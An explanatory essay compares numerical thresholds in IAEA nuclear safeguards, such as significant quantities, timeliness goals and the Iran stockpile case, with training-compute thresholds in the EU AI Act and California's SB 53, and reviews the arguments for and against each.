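# Numerical thresholds as stand-ins for qualitative obligations in arms control and AI rules

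## Why inspectors work with numbers

In arms control and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), a numerical threshold is a value of some measurable quantity at which a legal or practical consequence follows. Governments use thresholds when the duty they care about is qualitative and cannot be measured directly, so the measurable quantity serves as a proxy for it. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way since the 1970s, and AI legislators began doing so in the 2020s.

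The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, binds states without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept inspections meant to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons (Article III). Neither article specifies an amount of material in the text published by the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), however, have a numerical objective. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for its agreements with states, defines that objective as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount for which the possibility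 of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The inspectors must also state their technical conclusion as a figure, the material unaccounted for (MUF) in each accounting area over a given period, with its limits of accuracy. MUF is the difference between the amount recorded in the books and the amount measured.

This work is called IAEA safeguards, which the IAEA defines in the 2022 edition of its glossary as the technical means by which it verifies states' commitments under their safeguards agreements. These include accounts, measurements, seals and cameras. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, point out that the Agency's Statute, the NPT and the agreements themselves do not define "safeguards".

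AI laws also use numbers to stand in for qualitative concerns. The European Union's AI Act is concerned with general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 with "catastrophic risk". A California Assembly committee analysis of the bill says the second term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Regulators under both laws nevertheless start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP here is a count, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26.

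### Why nobody can check the duty itself

Diversion depends partly on what a state means to do with nuclear material, and inspectors cannot tell that from the material itself. Stored plutonium looks the same whether its owner plans to use it in a reactor or a bomb. In a booklet for general readers, the IAEA (1983) wrote that international secretariats cannot evaluate or speculate about the intentions of states, so safeguards must deal with physically observable and, as far as possible, measurable facts. The agency still applies this rule in acquisition path analysis, where analysts work out the routes by which a state could obtain weapon material but do not judge whether the state intends to follow any of them.

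Much of the danger also lies in what a state might do later. Any party may leave the NPT on three months' notice, and could then use its civil nuclear material for weapons, so inspectors who wait for certainty will act too late. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, thinks inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished weapon in a state under full inspection, and would more probably find signs of weapons-related work. The negotiators of the model agreement allowed for this by including diversion "for purposes unknown" in the objective, so the Agency does not have to prove what the material was for. According to Carlson, the Agency's Board of Governors must still have enough evidence to find diversion more likely than not, and must seriously examine any reasonable explanation the state offers.

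Nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI model in advance either. California's definition of catastrophic harm includes a number, 50 people, but they would be victims of an event that the law exists to prevent.

There is also disagreement about what the words mean. By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states for non-compliance, yet Carlson was surprised to find that "diversion" and "non-compliance" still had no accepted definitions. The IAEA's 2001 glossary had described diversion, for states under NPT safeguards, as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. Carlson objected that if this were the whole meaning, a state could escape the prohibition by never declaring the material. The broader wording in the 2022 edition covers all material that a state must place under safeguards.

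For AI, even the underlying science is disputed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by California's governor, that experts disagree on how likely severe harms are and that the evaluation of AI models lacks a rigorous science. An official who had to establish catastrophic risk for each model would reopen that dispute every time.

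### What a number buys

For the IAEA, equal treatment is a legal requirement, since its Statute forbids discrimination between member states. A finding that rested on an inspector's view of a government's character would invite the charge of bias, whereas a kilogram weighs the same everywhere. In 1983 the Agency's normal practice was to spend the same number of inspection days on every facility of a given type, whatever the country. It worked on the assumption that any state might divert, and compared this with airport security, where searching every passenger implies no suspicion of a particular one. (It now adapts its approach to each state, but by means of six factors that it regards as objective, such as the type of agreement in force and the state's fuel cycle.)

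A uniform threshold ignores differences between countries. The IAEA conceded that the loss of one significant quantity (SQ) of nuclear material might have considerable political and military importance in one country and much less in another, and would have hardly any in a state that already had a nuclear arsenal.

Numbers also make a rule predictable. A developer can estimate the compute of a planned training run from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and so knows before spending the money whether a legal duty is likely to apply. A regulator can use the same estimate at the planning stage, before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. In nuclear inspection, the Agency's timeliness goals serve a similar purpose. They set how soon after a diversion the Agency should be able to detect it, based on estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material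 into weapon components.

Outsiders can check a number. Under the model agreement, the IAEA makes its own measurements to verify the findings of the state's accounting system, and a second laboratory can repeat an analysis of a sample. The parties may still disagree about a weight or an instrument, but that is easier to settle than a disagreement about a government's motives.

The number is still only a proxy for the duty. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the EU's compute figure is meant to capture the most advanced models. Regulators must therefore infer capability from compute and risk from capability, and either inference can fail. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", which seems a fair description of thresholds in both fields.

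### Four jobs for a threshold

Some numbers are limits that a party may not cross. In SALT I and other bilateral treaties of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited the missiles they could build and the size of their underground nuclear tests. Exceeding such a limit is itself the violation, and a test just below the maximum is lawful.

A significant quantity is a detection goal for inspectors. It sets how large a loss the inspection plan should be able to reveal, but a state breaks its promise whether it diverts 2 kilograms of plutonium to a weapons programme or 20. In 1983 the IAEA aimed for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, with a false-alarm probability of less than 5 per cent, and it described its detection goals as guidelines rather than rigid requirements.

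Under California's SB 53, developers may train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but crossing that threshold triggers further scrutiny and may bring new duties. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), certain developers must publish a framework for frontier AI, post a report before they make a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

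EU law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 allow the provider to contest this classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

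Setting a number too high does less damage in a detection goal than in a limit. An excessive limit on weapons permits states to build more of them, whereas diversion remains forbidden even if the detection goal is too high, and inspectors may still discover it. At a few plants that handled large amounts of low enriched uranium, the IAEA could not measure precisely enough to detect the loss of one SQ with the desired confidence, so it accepted inspection goals of up to five SQs. In low enriched uranium, the isotope uranium-235 makes up less than 20 per cent of the total, compared with about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. The IAEA argued that a diverter would still have to enrich the uranium further or irradiate it in a reactor to make plutonium, and that either step would give inspectors another chance to detect the diversion. It admitted that the position was "not entirely satisfactory".

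If the value is too low, a limit outlaws harmless activity, whereas a trigger only makes some developers file a few extra reports, and a presumption only puts them to the trouble of a rebuttal. Rough measurement also causes more trouble for a limit than for a trigger. A developer unsure whether it has passed a reporting line can simply file the report, but two rival powers unsure whether one of them has passed a treaty limit have a dispute about a breach.

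### The parts of a threshold

A numerical threshold has six parts, and the value gets most of the attention. The table lists all six for plutonium under IAEA safeguards and for the EU's presumption.

| Part | Significant quantity of plutonium | EU compute presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: what someone measures | Mass of plutonium | Training compute |
| Value: where the line lies | 8 kg | More than 10^25 FLOP |
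| Counting rule: what to add up, over what period, and who does it | Losses at one facility over one accounting period | All computation used for training, cumulatively |
| Measurement: how anyone establishes the total | Weighing, sampling and analysis by the operator, with independent checks by inspectors | Chiefly the developer's own records and estimates |
| Consequence: what follows at the line | Inspectors plan their work to detect a loss of this size | The law presumes high-impact capabilities, and the provider may contest this |
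| Revision procedure: who may change the rule, and how | The IAEA, which in 1983 described its detection goals as provisional | The Commission, which has power to amend the figure |

Even a well-chosen threshold can fail if the rule for counting against it is weak. If inspectors look for one significant quantity (SQ) at each facility, a state could in theory take a little less than that from each of many facilities and collect enough for a weapon. The IAEA considered this scheme unattractive because it would require a concerted effort by many plants and their staff, and because an inspection regime strict enough to rule it out would be politically unacceptable. That judgement was as much about politics as about physics, and the Agency wrote that nobody can deduce its detection goals from physical or technical axioms.

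The revision procedure matters because the relation between the proxy and the danger changes. Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, provides for adjusting the compute threshold as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and for supplementing it with capability benchmarks. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change its value.

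### False positives and false negatives

A threshold stands in for a judgment about whether a case is dangerous. It produces an error when it classifies a dangerous case as safe or a safe case as dangerous.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous case** | Correctly caught | False negative: the rule misses it |
| **Harmless case** | False positive: the rule catches it needlessly | Correctly left alone |

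Suppose a regulator faces 100 AI models, of which 5 are dangerous. A low threshold catches 30 models, including all 5 dangerous ones, so it produces 25 false positives and no false negatives. A higher threshold catches 6 models, 3 of them dangerous, which cuts the false positives to 3 but misses 2 dangerous models. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs a proxy that tracks the danger more closely. The proxy may also become less accurate once people start to aim at the number, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

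Lawmakers have anticipated both false positives and false negatives. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would miss these models. In the EU, a provider can rebut a false positive, and the Commission can designate a model to correct a false negative.

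In nuclear inspection, a false positive can come from a wrong measurement, which makes material seem to be missing when it is all there, or from a correct measurement with an innocent explanation, such as material stuck to the inside of process equipment. The IAEA reported that its inspectors found numerous anomalies every year, most of them minor, and usually traced them to causes such as printing errors, differences of interpretation, measurement errors and failed instruments. It could tolerate so many because the consequence of an anomaly was a follow-up inquiry. The 5 per cent false-alarm figure was only for working out how many samples to take, and the actual rate was far lower once inspectors had looked into each case.

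In practice, nobody can fill in the four cells with confidence, because that would take direct knowledge of which cases are dangerous. Regulators adopted a number because they lacked that knowledge. They still have to decide how many harmless cases to burden to catch one dangerous one, and that depends on what happens to cases above the threshold. Regulators who require only a report can set a low threshold and accept many false positives, but those who ban the activity need much better evidence that the cases above the threshold are dangerous.

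## Deriving a number from the danger: the IAEA's significant quantities and timeliness goals

The IAEA's model agreement puts no figures on "timely detection" or "significant quantities". The figures came from the Agency's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts. SAGSI estimated how much material a state would need for its first bomb and how long it would take to turn that material into bomb parts. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that SAGSI submitted its estimates in 1977 and that the Agency accepted them as provisional.

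### How much material

The IAEA lists these values in the 2022 edition of its glossary:

| Material | One significant quantity (SQ) |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (containing less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
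| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The Agency calls the first three materials "direct use", because a state could make a weapon from them without enriching them further or transforming them in a reactor, and the last two "indirect use". The SQ for enriched uranium is measured in uranium-235 alone, so the total weight of uranium depends on the enrichment. At 90 per cent enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kg of uranium, and at 20 per cent it is contained in 125 kg.

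The 8 kg figure for plutonium starts from the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945. It was an implosion weapon, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction runs through it. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, put its plutonium at 6.1 kg and its yield at 20 kilotons, equivalent to 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Officials usually gave 5 to 6 kg as the minimum for a simple first weapon, and the IAEA added an allowance for material that a state would lose in processing and machining. If the starting point is the Nagasaki bomb's 6.1 kg, the allowance is 1.9 kg, or nearly a quarter of the total.

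The IAEA cited a 1967 United Nations document as its source for the plutonium, uranium-233 and high enriched uranium values. It warned readers not to confuse these values with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. In a footnote that Cochran and Paine quote, it also acknowledged that states with nuclear weapons could use much less material by using "highly sophisticated techniques", but it set those techniques aside as special cases.

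The value for high enriched uranium also assumes an implosion design. The Hiroshima bomb used a simpler method, firing one piece of uranium into another, and according to Cochran it contained about 64 kg of high enriched uranium, well over one SQ.

The 75 kg figure for low enriched uranium is harder to reconstruct. A state would first have to enrich the material, and an enrichment plant divides its feed into a richer product and a poorer waste, called tails. Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the weight of product follows from the three concentrations:

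product = feed × (feed % − tails %) ÷ (product % − tails %)

Cochran worked this out for 375 kg of uranium at 20 per cent, the top of the low enriched range, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235. Enriching it to 93.5 per cent, with tails of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, yields 79 to 80 kg of uranium, which is three SQs of high enriched uranium. For 10 tonnes of natural uranium, the same formula gives between 1.6 and 2 SQs. By the IAEA's measure, one SQ of indirect-use material can therefore supply more than one bomb, though only after a further step that inspectors may notice.

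### How much time

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on estimates called conversion times, which cover the time needed to turn nuclear material into finished metal weapon components. The estimates assume that all the necessary plants exist, that the state has tested its processes, perhaps by making dummy components, and that it has already built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the device.

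Cochran quotes the goals themselves from the 2001 edition of the glossary. The table sets them beside the conversion times.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
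| Uranium below 20% enrichment, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Irradiated fuel has been in a working reactor and is so radioactive that a state needs shielded equipment to handle it. The state must also extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing, before it can make any metal. This is why the time in the third row is months instead of weeks.

Cochran tested the estimate for metal against the wartime record. He compared the date when the uranium plant at Oak Ridge had produced enough material with the date when the last components of the Hiroshima bomb left New Mexico by air, and inferred that Los Alamos made those components in nine days or less. He therefore found 7 to 10 days reasonable for a state today.

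A state without a reprocessing plant would need longer than the time in the third row. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study that found a small, crude plant could be running four to six months after construction began and could produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. The IAEA's figure excludes construction time because the IAEA assumes that the plant already exists, perhaps in secret.

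### From the figures to an inspection schedule

Under the Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995, the inspection goal for each facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity component requires inspectors to do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over a material balance period, usually a year. This covers protracted diversion, in which a state removes material a little at a time until it has a full SQ. The timeliness component covers abrupt diversion, in which a state takes an SQ all at once, and requires checks at intervals during the year.

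Under the timeliness goals in the second table alone, a store with several SQs of separated plutonium needs a check every month, a pond of spent reactor fuel every three months, and a stock of fresh low enriched fuel every year, which inspectors can combine with the annual inventory. The SQ determines how thorough each check must be, since a sample large enough to reveal the loss of 8 kg may well miss the loss of 2 kg.

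Heinonen (2017), who once headed the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote that the Agency puts more emphasis on attaining the quantity component than the timeliness component. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, found that the Agency rarely met its timeliness goals and lacked the resources to carry out many more inspections.

In its present state-by-state plans, the Agency may allow longer intervals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. The plans still use the SQ as their unit. An acquisition path, for instance, is defined as a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one SQ in metal form, and a performance target may be the required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a set period. Outsiders now find it harder to see how often inspectors reach such targets. Heinonen noted in an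 analysis published by the think tank FDD (2017) that the guidelines still required minimum quantity and timeliness goals but that the Agency's yearly implementation report no longer included the results.

### A worked example: Iran's 60 per cent uranium

Journalists and governments often use SQs to convert a stockpile into a number of bombs. Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent is the best-known current case. The IAEA estimated this stock at 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). On that day Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States joined, against Iranian nuclear sites. The conversion takes two steps:

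440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 SQs

This arithmetic is behind reports such as Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, which used an IAEA yardstick to put Iran's stock at enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

The result is slightly too high if some of the uranium was below 60 per cent. At an average of 58 per cent, it would be 10.2. It also measures only material, and Iran would still have to convert the uranium to metal and build the rest of each weapon. The result is not a ceiling, because a skilled designer could make more than ten weapons from the same stock. It is also not evidence of diversion, since a state can hold ten SQs under full inspection without breaking its agreement.

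The figure does indicate how much inspection the stock needs. Unirradiated high enriched uranium is direct-use material, so the one-month goal applies, and inspectors have to check a stock of ten SQs closely enough to detect the loss of a tenth of it.

Since June 2025 the Agency has been unable to do this. In February 2026 it reported that it could give no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026, in which the Agency stated that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. The Agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the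 bombing, or whether the plant contained nuclear material. On 18 November the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that it did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

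By mid-November 2026 the gap had therefore lasted 17 months, against a goal of one month. The figure of 10.6 SQs still shows how much is at stake, but it describes the stock on the last day the Agency could vouch for it. Dawn reported that the Agency and Western powers believe, without having measured it, that most of the material is still intact.

### The case that the quantities are too high

In 1994 Cochran and Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its direct-use values by a factor of about eight. They had estimated how much material a bomb needs at different yields and levels of design skill. The lowest and highest yields in their 1995 revision were as follows:

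| Yield | Plutonium: low skill | Medium | High | High enriched uranium: low skill | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1.5 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg | 4 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3.5 kg | 3 kg | 16 kg | 9 kg | 5 kg |

Every figure is below the corresponding SQ, even for an unskilled designer who wants a Nagasaki-sized explosion. If nothing were lost, Iran's 264.5 kg of uranium-235 would make about 294 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. At the estimated 16 kg per weapon, that is enough for 18 weapons, more than the SQ implies.

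Cochran and Paine supported their calculations with historical evidence. In Operation Ranger, a 1951 test series, the United States exploded one device with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and another with 5 to 6 kg of highly enriched uranium, each yielding about a kiloton. By the 1990s the US government allowed its weapon experts to acknowledge that 4 kg of plutonium was enough for a bomb. The techniques that the IAEA had set aside as special cases were therefore more than 40 years old, and much of the necessary knowledge was in the open literature. The rules also applied to technically sophisticated countries such as Japan and Germany.

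They also objected to the allowance for processing losses, because a state can recover a good part of the lost material. More fundamentally, they thought that an SQ should be well below the minimum for a bomb, since a state might take material from several places. They proposed 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kg for uranium-235.

Other specialists agreed more with lowering the SQ than with the size of the proposed cut. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the plutonium value lowered to 4 kg "and perhaps somewhat less". Carson Mark, who had headed weapon design at Los Alamos, opposed announcing any lower standard, arguing that it was not clear that terrorist groups could build a bomb with so little. That is a weak objection to changing the SQ, because the SQ concerns diversion by states.

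In *Falling Behind*, a volume from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, Sokolski (2008) argued that the SQs, conversion times and timeliness goals were all more than 30 years old and needed updating. He considered detection timely only if other states still had time to intervene before the diverter had a weapon. He wanted governments on the IAEA's Board to make their own assessments and publish them.

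### The case that the deadlines are too long

The complaint about time rests on the IAEA's own figures, so it requires no knowledge of weapon design. The Agency's 2001 glossary stated that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. Yet for plutonium metal, the Agency estimated a conversion time of 7 to 10 days and set a detection goal of one month. A state that removed the metal just after an inspection could finish making weapon components about three weeks before the inspectors returned. Cochran called this mismatch "puzzling".

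He also thought even a month was too short for diplomacy. After a detection, IAEA staff have to write a report, the Board has to consider it, and the UN Security Council may then have to act. If conversion takes ten days, no inspection schedule can provide that time, so for separated plutonium and high enriched uranium the problem is letting a state hold the material at all. Sokolski drew the same conclusion and urged the Agency to admit that it could monitor some plants but not give timely warning there, especially at those that handle bulk material and cannot measure it exactly.

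### The reply: a planning value

The IAEA did not defend 8 kg as the minimum needed for a bomb. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 that the Agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high. "They set the benchmarks," he said of the member states, which preferred the existing values partly because of the cost of inspection. Bruno Pellaud, the head of safeguards, gave the formal answer in a letter that Cochran and Paine reprint. He wrote that the Agency had repeatedly reviewed the values, considering the mass and isotopic make-up of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the costs of inspection, and had each time found too little reason to change them.

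Pellaud added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, so assurance does not disappear just below 8 kg. Suppose, for example, that a store holds 100 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and an inspector opens 25 of them at random. If a state has emptied eight, the inspector has a 91 per cent chance of opening at least one of the empty ones. The chance is 69 per cent if the state has emptied four, which is still a serious risk for the state, and 25 per cent if it has emptied only one.

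Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, also argues that the SQ is best read as a planning value. The IAEA uses it to set the type and frequency of inspections, and it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. But Moore adds that there is arguably a "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough for a weapon without the IAEA noticing.

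### Which criticisms survive

The reply does answer the charge that the IAEA made an elementary physics mistake, because a planner may choose a round figure above the true minimum as long as inspectors still have a fair chance of catching smaller diversions. The reply also weakens the argument for 1 kg, which corresponds to the most skilled designer and the smallest yield in Cochran and Paine's table. Cochran based the estimates on his own calculations, government documents and conversations with weapon experts who would not be named.

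The reply is less convincing against a value of about 4 kg. The Agency defines an SQ as the amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The US government has acknowledged that 4 kg can be enough, so nobody can exclude the possibility at 5 kg or 6 kg either. If cost is one of the reasons for 8 kg, as both Pellaud and Kyd indicated, the number combines an estimate of the danger with a budget decision, but the definition mentions only the danger. The Agency could resolve this mismatch by changing the definition or lowering the value.

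The two sets of figures are also based on different assumptions about the diverter. The SQ assumes a beginner who copies a 1945 design and wastes a quarter of the plutonium. The conversion time assumes a state that has built every plant, rehearsed every process and tested everything except the nuclear core. Such a state would probably need less than 8 kg. Each assumption may be defensible alone, but together they make the IAEA's standard cautious about time and lenient about quantity, so it is hard to describe as either a worst case or a likely one.

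Calling the SQ a planning value does not answer the criticism of the one-month goal. Perhaps the best defence is that few states have prepared as thoroughly as the conversion time assumes, so a month may be realistic for most of them. But then the Agency is not applying its own premise, that it cannot rule out such preparations in any state, to the materials where that premise matters most.

### What lower values would cost

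Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium SQ from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. In the store with 100 containers, the work per visit would rise by a similar factor. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 4 kg instead of 8 kg, the inspector must open 44 containers instead of 25, about three-quarters more. For a loss of 1 kg, the inspector must open 90, which is 3.6 times as many as for 8 kg.

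Applying these ratios to the whole Agency takes some guesswork. Roberts counts 1,750 inspections in 2010. If half of them concerned direct-use material, which is only an assumption, doubling that half would add 875 inspections a year, a 50 per cent increase in the total. Moving to 1 kg would add work equal to about 2,300 inspections and more than double the total. Kyd gave a similar estimate, saying that the $68 million the Agency then spent each year on inspections could easily double if it had to account for losses at lower levels. The cost would be higher now because the amount of material has grown. The number of SQs under safeguards rose fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while inspection days stayed roughly constant.

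A lower SQ would also raise plant operators' costs. Cochran and Paine describe a fuel plant that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg of that stays in the equipment, where instruments can measure it only to within 10 per cent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. The uncertainty would become a serious concern after about five years with an SQ of 8 kg, but within the first year with an SQ of 1 kg, and the IAEA would then have to ask the operator to stop production and clean out the equipment. Cochran and Paine regard the earlier cleanout as a reason to lower the SQ, because up to 7.5 kg could otherwise go missing within the measurement error. An executive of British Nuclear Fuels' American subsidiary told the *New York Times* that the new instruments alone would "drive the economics haywire".

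Shorter deadlines would be even more expensive if people had to do all the checking. Replacing monthly visits with visits every ten days would raise the number from 12 a year to 36 or 37. Sensors could take over much of this work at stores where the material is kept as countable items. Sokolski reported in 2008 that the Agency left its cameras unattended for 90 days or more at most sites, often without knowing whether they were still running, and recommended equipment that sends its data to Vienna almost immediately. For such stores, this equipment seems a better first use of money than lowering the SQ, because it would bring detection closer to the IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days for conversion.

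## Setting a training-compute threshold for AI

The IAEA could work out its significant quantities from a bomb that had already exploded, but when legislators began writing AI thresholds in 2023, no AI model had caused the kind of catastrophe they feared. They therefore chose training compute, which had tended to rise with a model's abilities, and set the threshold near the amount used to train the largest models of the day.

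### Why compute

A developer trains a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error, or loss. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to past training runs. In these formulas, the loss falls smoothly as compute grows, provided that the developer adds parameters and data in the right proportion. Models with a lower loss have generally been better at practical tasks.

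That second relation is less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions got almost no addition, subtraction or multiplication problems right, but scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, since a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual progress. The possibility of a jump gives regulators a reason to examine the largest models first. It also means nobody can say in advance how much compute a particular dangerous ability will need.

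Developers can estimate compute in advance from the model's design as well as from the hardware. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

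6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the hardware estimate with one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take 5,300 chips about ten weeks. A real run needs more chips or more time, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A cloud company that rents out the chips can do this calculation without seeing the model or its training data, so outsiders can partly check a developer's figure. The check is only partial because the company may not know whether a customer used the chips for one large model or several small ones.

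### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the most complete early case for compute thresholds. They added two advantages to those above, one of which is that compute is hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less useful, but using less compute with the same training methods produces a worse model.

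Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These figures cover only the hardware for the final run and assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most start-ups without naming them. This protection weakens over time, since the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

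They called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because the inference from one to the other can fail at any step. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, neither of which training compute measures.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light and provisional obligations. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards it needs. Any precautions taken in the meantime can lapse if the model turns out to be harmless. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. The number of users is a reasonable way to decide which platforms to examine, though it does not prove that a platform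 is harmful. Heim and Koessler would not tie most AI rules, such as those on copyright or discrimination in hiring, to compute.

### The case that the link is too weak

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) disputed the link between compute and capability. Hooker then headed the research group Cohere For AI, according to *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere. The essay's main evidence is that small models were catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard for openly available models, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

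Hooker attributes these gains to cleaner data and better training methods, such as training a small model on text generated by a larger one. Other techniques improve a model after training, for example by letting it look up documents or work through a problem in steps. These techniques add little or nothing to training compute, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A new architecture could change the relation between compute and capability altogether.

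Any fixed threshold also assumes that risks change at about that scale, and Hooker argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting this. The threshold treats two models trained with the same compute alike, even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also treats different kinds of model unevenly, because models for biology or computer code usually need less compute than general language models, while models that cover many languages need more.

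The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters instead of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, the two runs took about 7 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model had less than a twentieth of the parameters but about a fifth of the compute. Better methods did make up for this fivefold difference in compute, which supports Hooker, but the gap between the EU's and California's thresholds is larger. The comparison also does not test Heim and Koessler's claim that more compute gives more capability when the methods are the same, since the models came from different years and used different methods.

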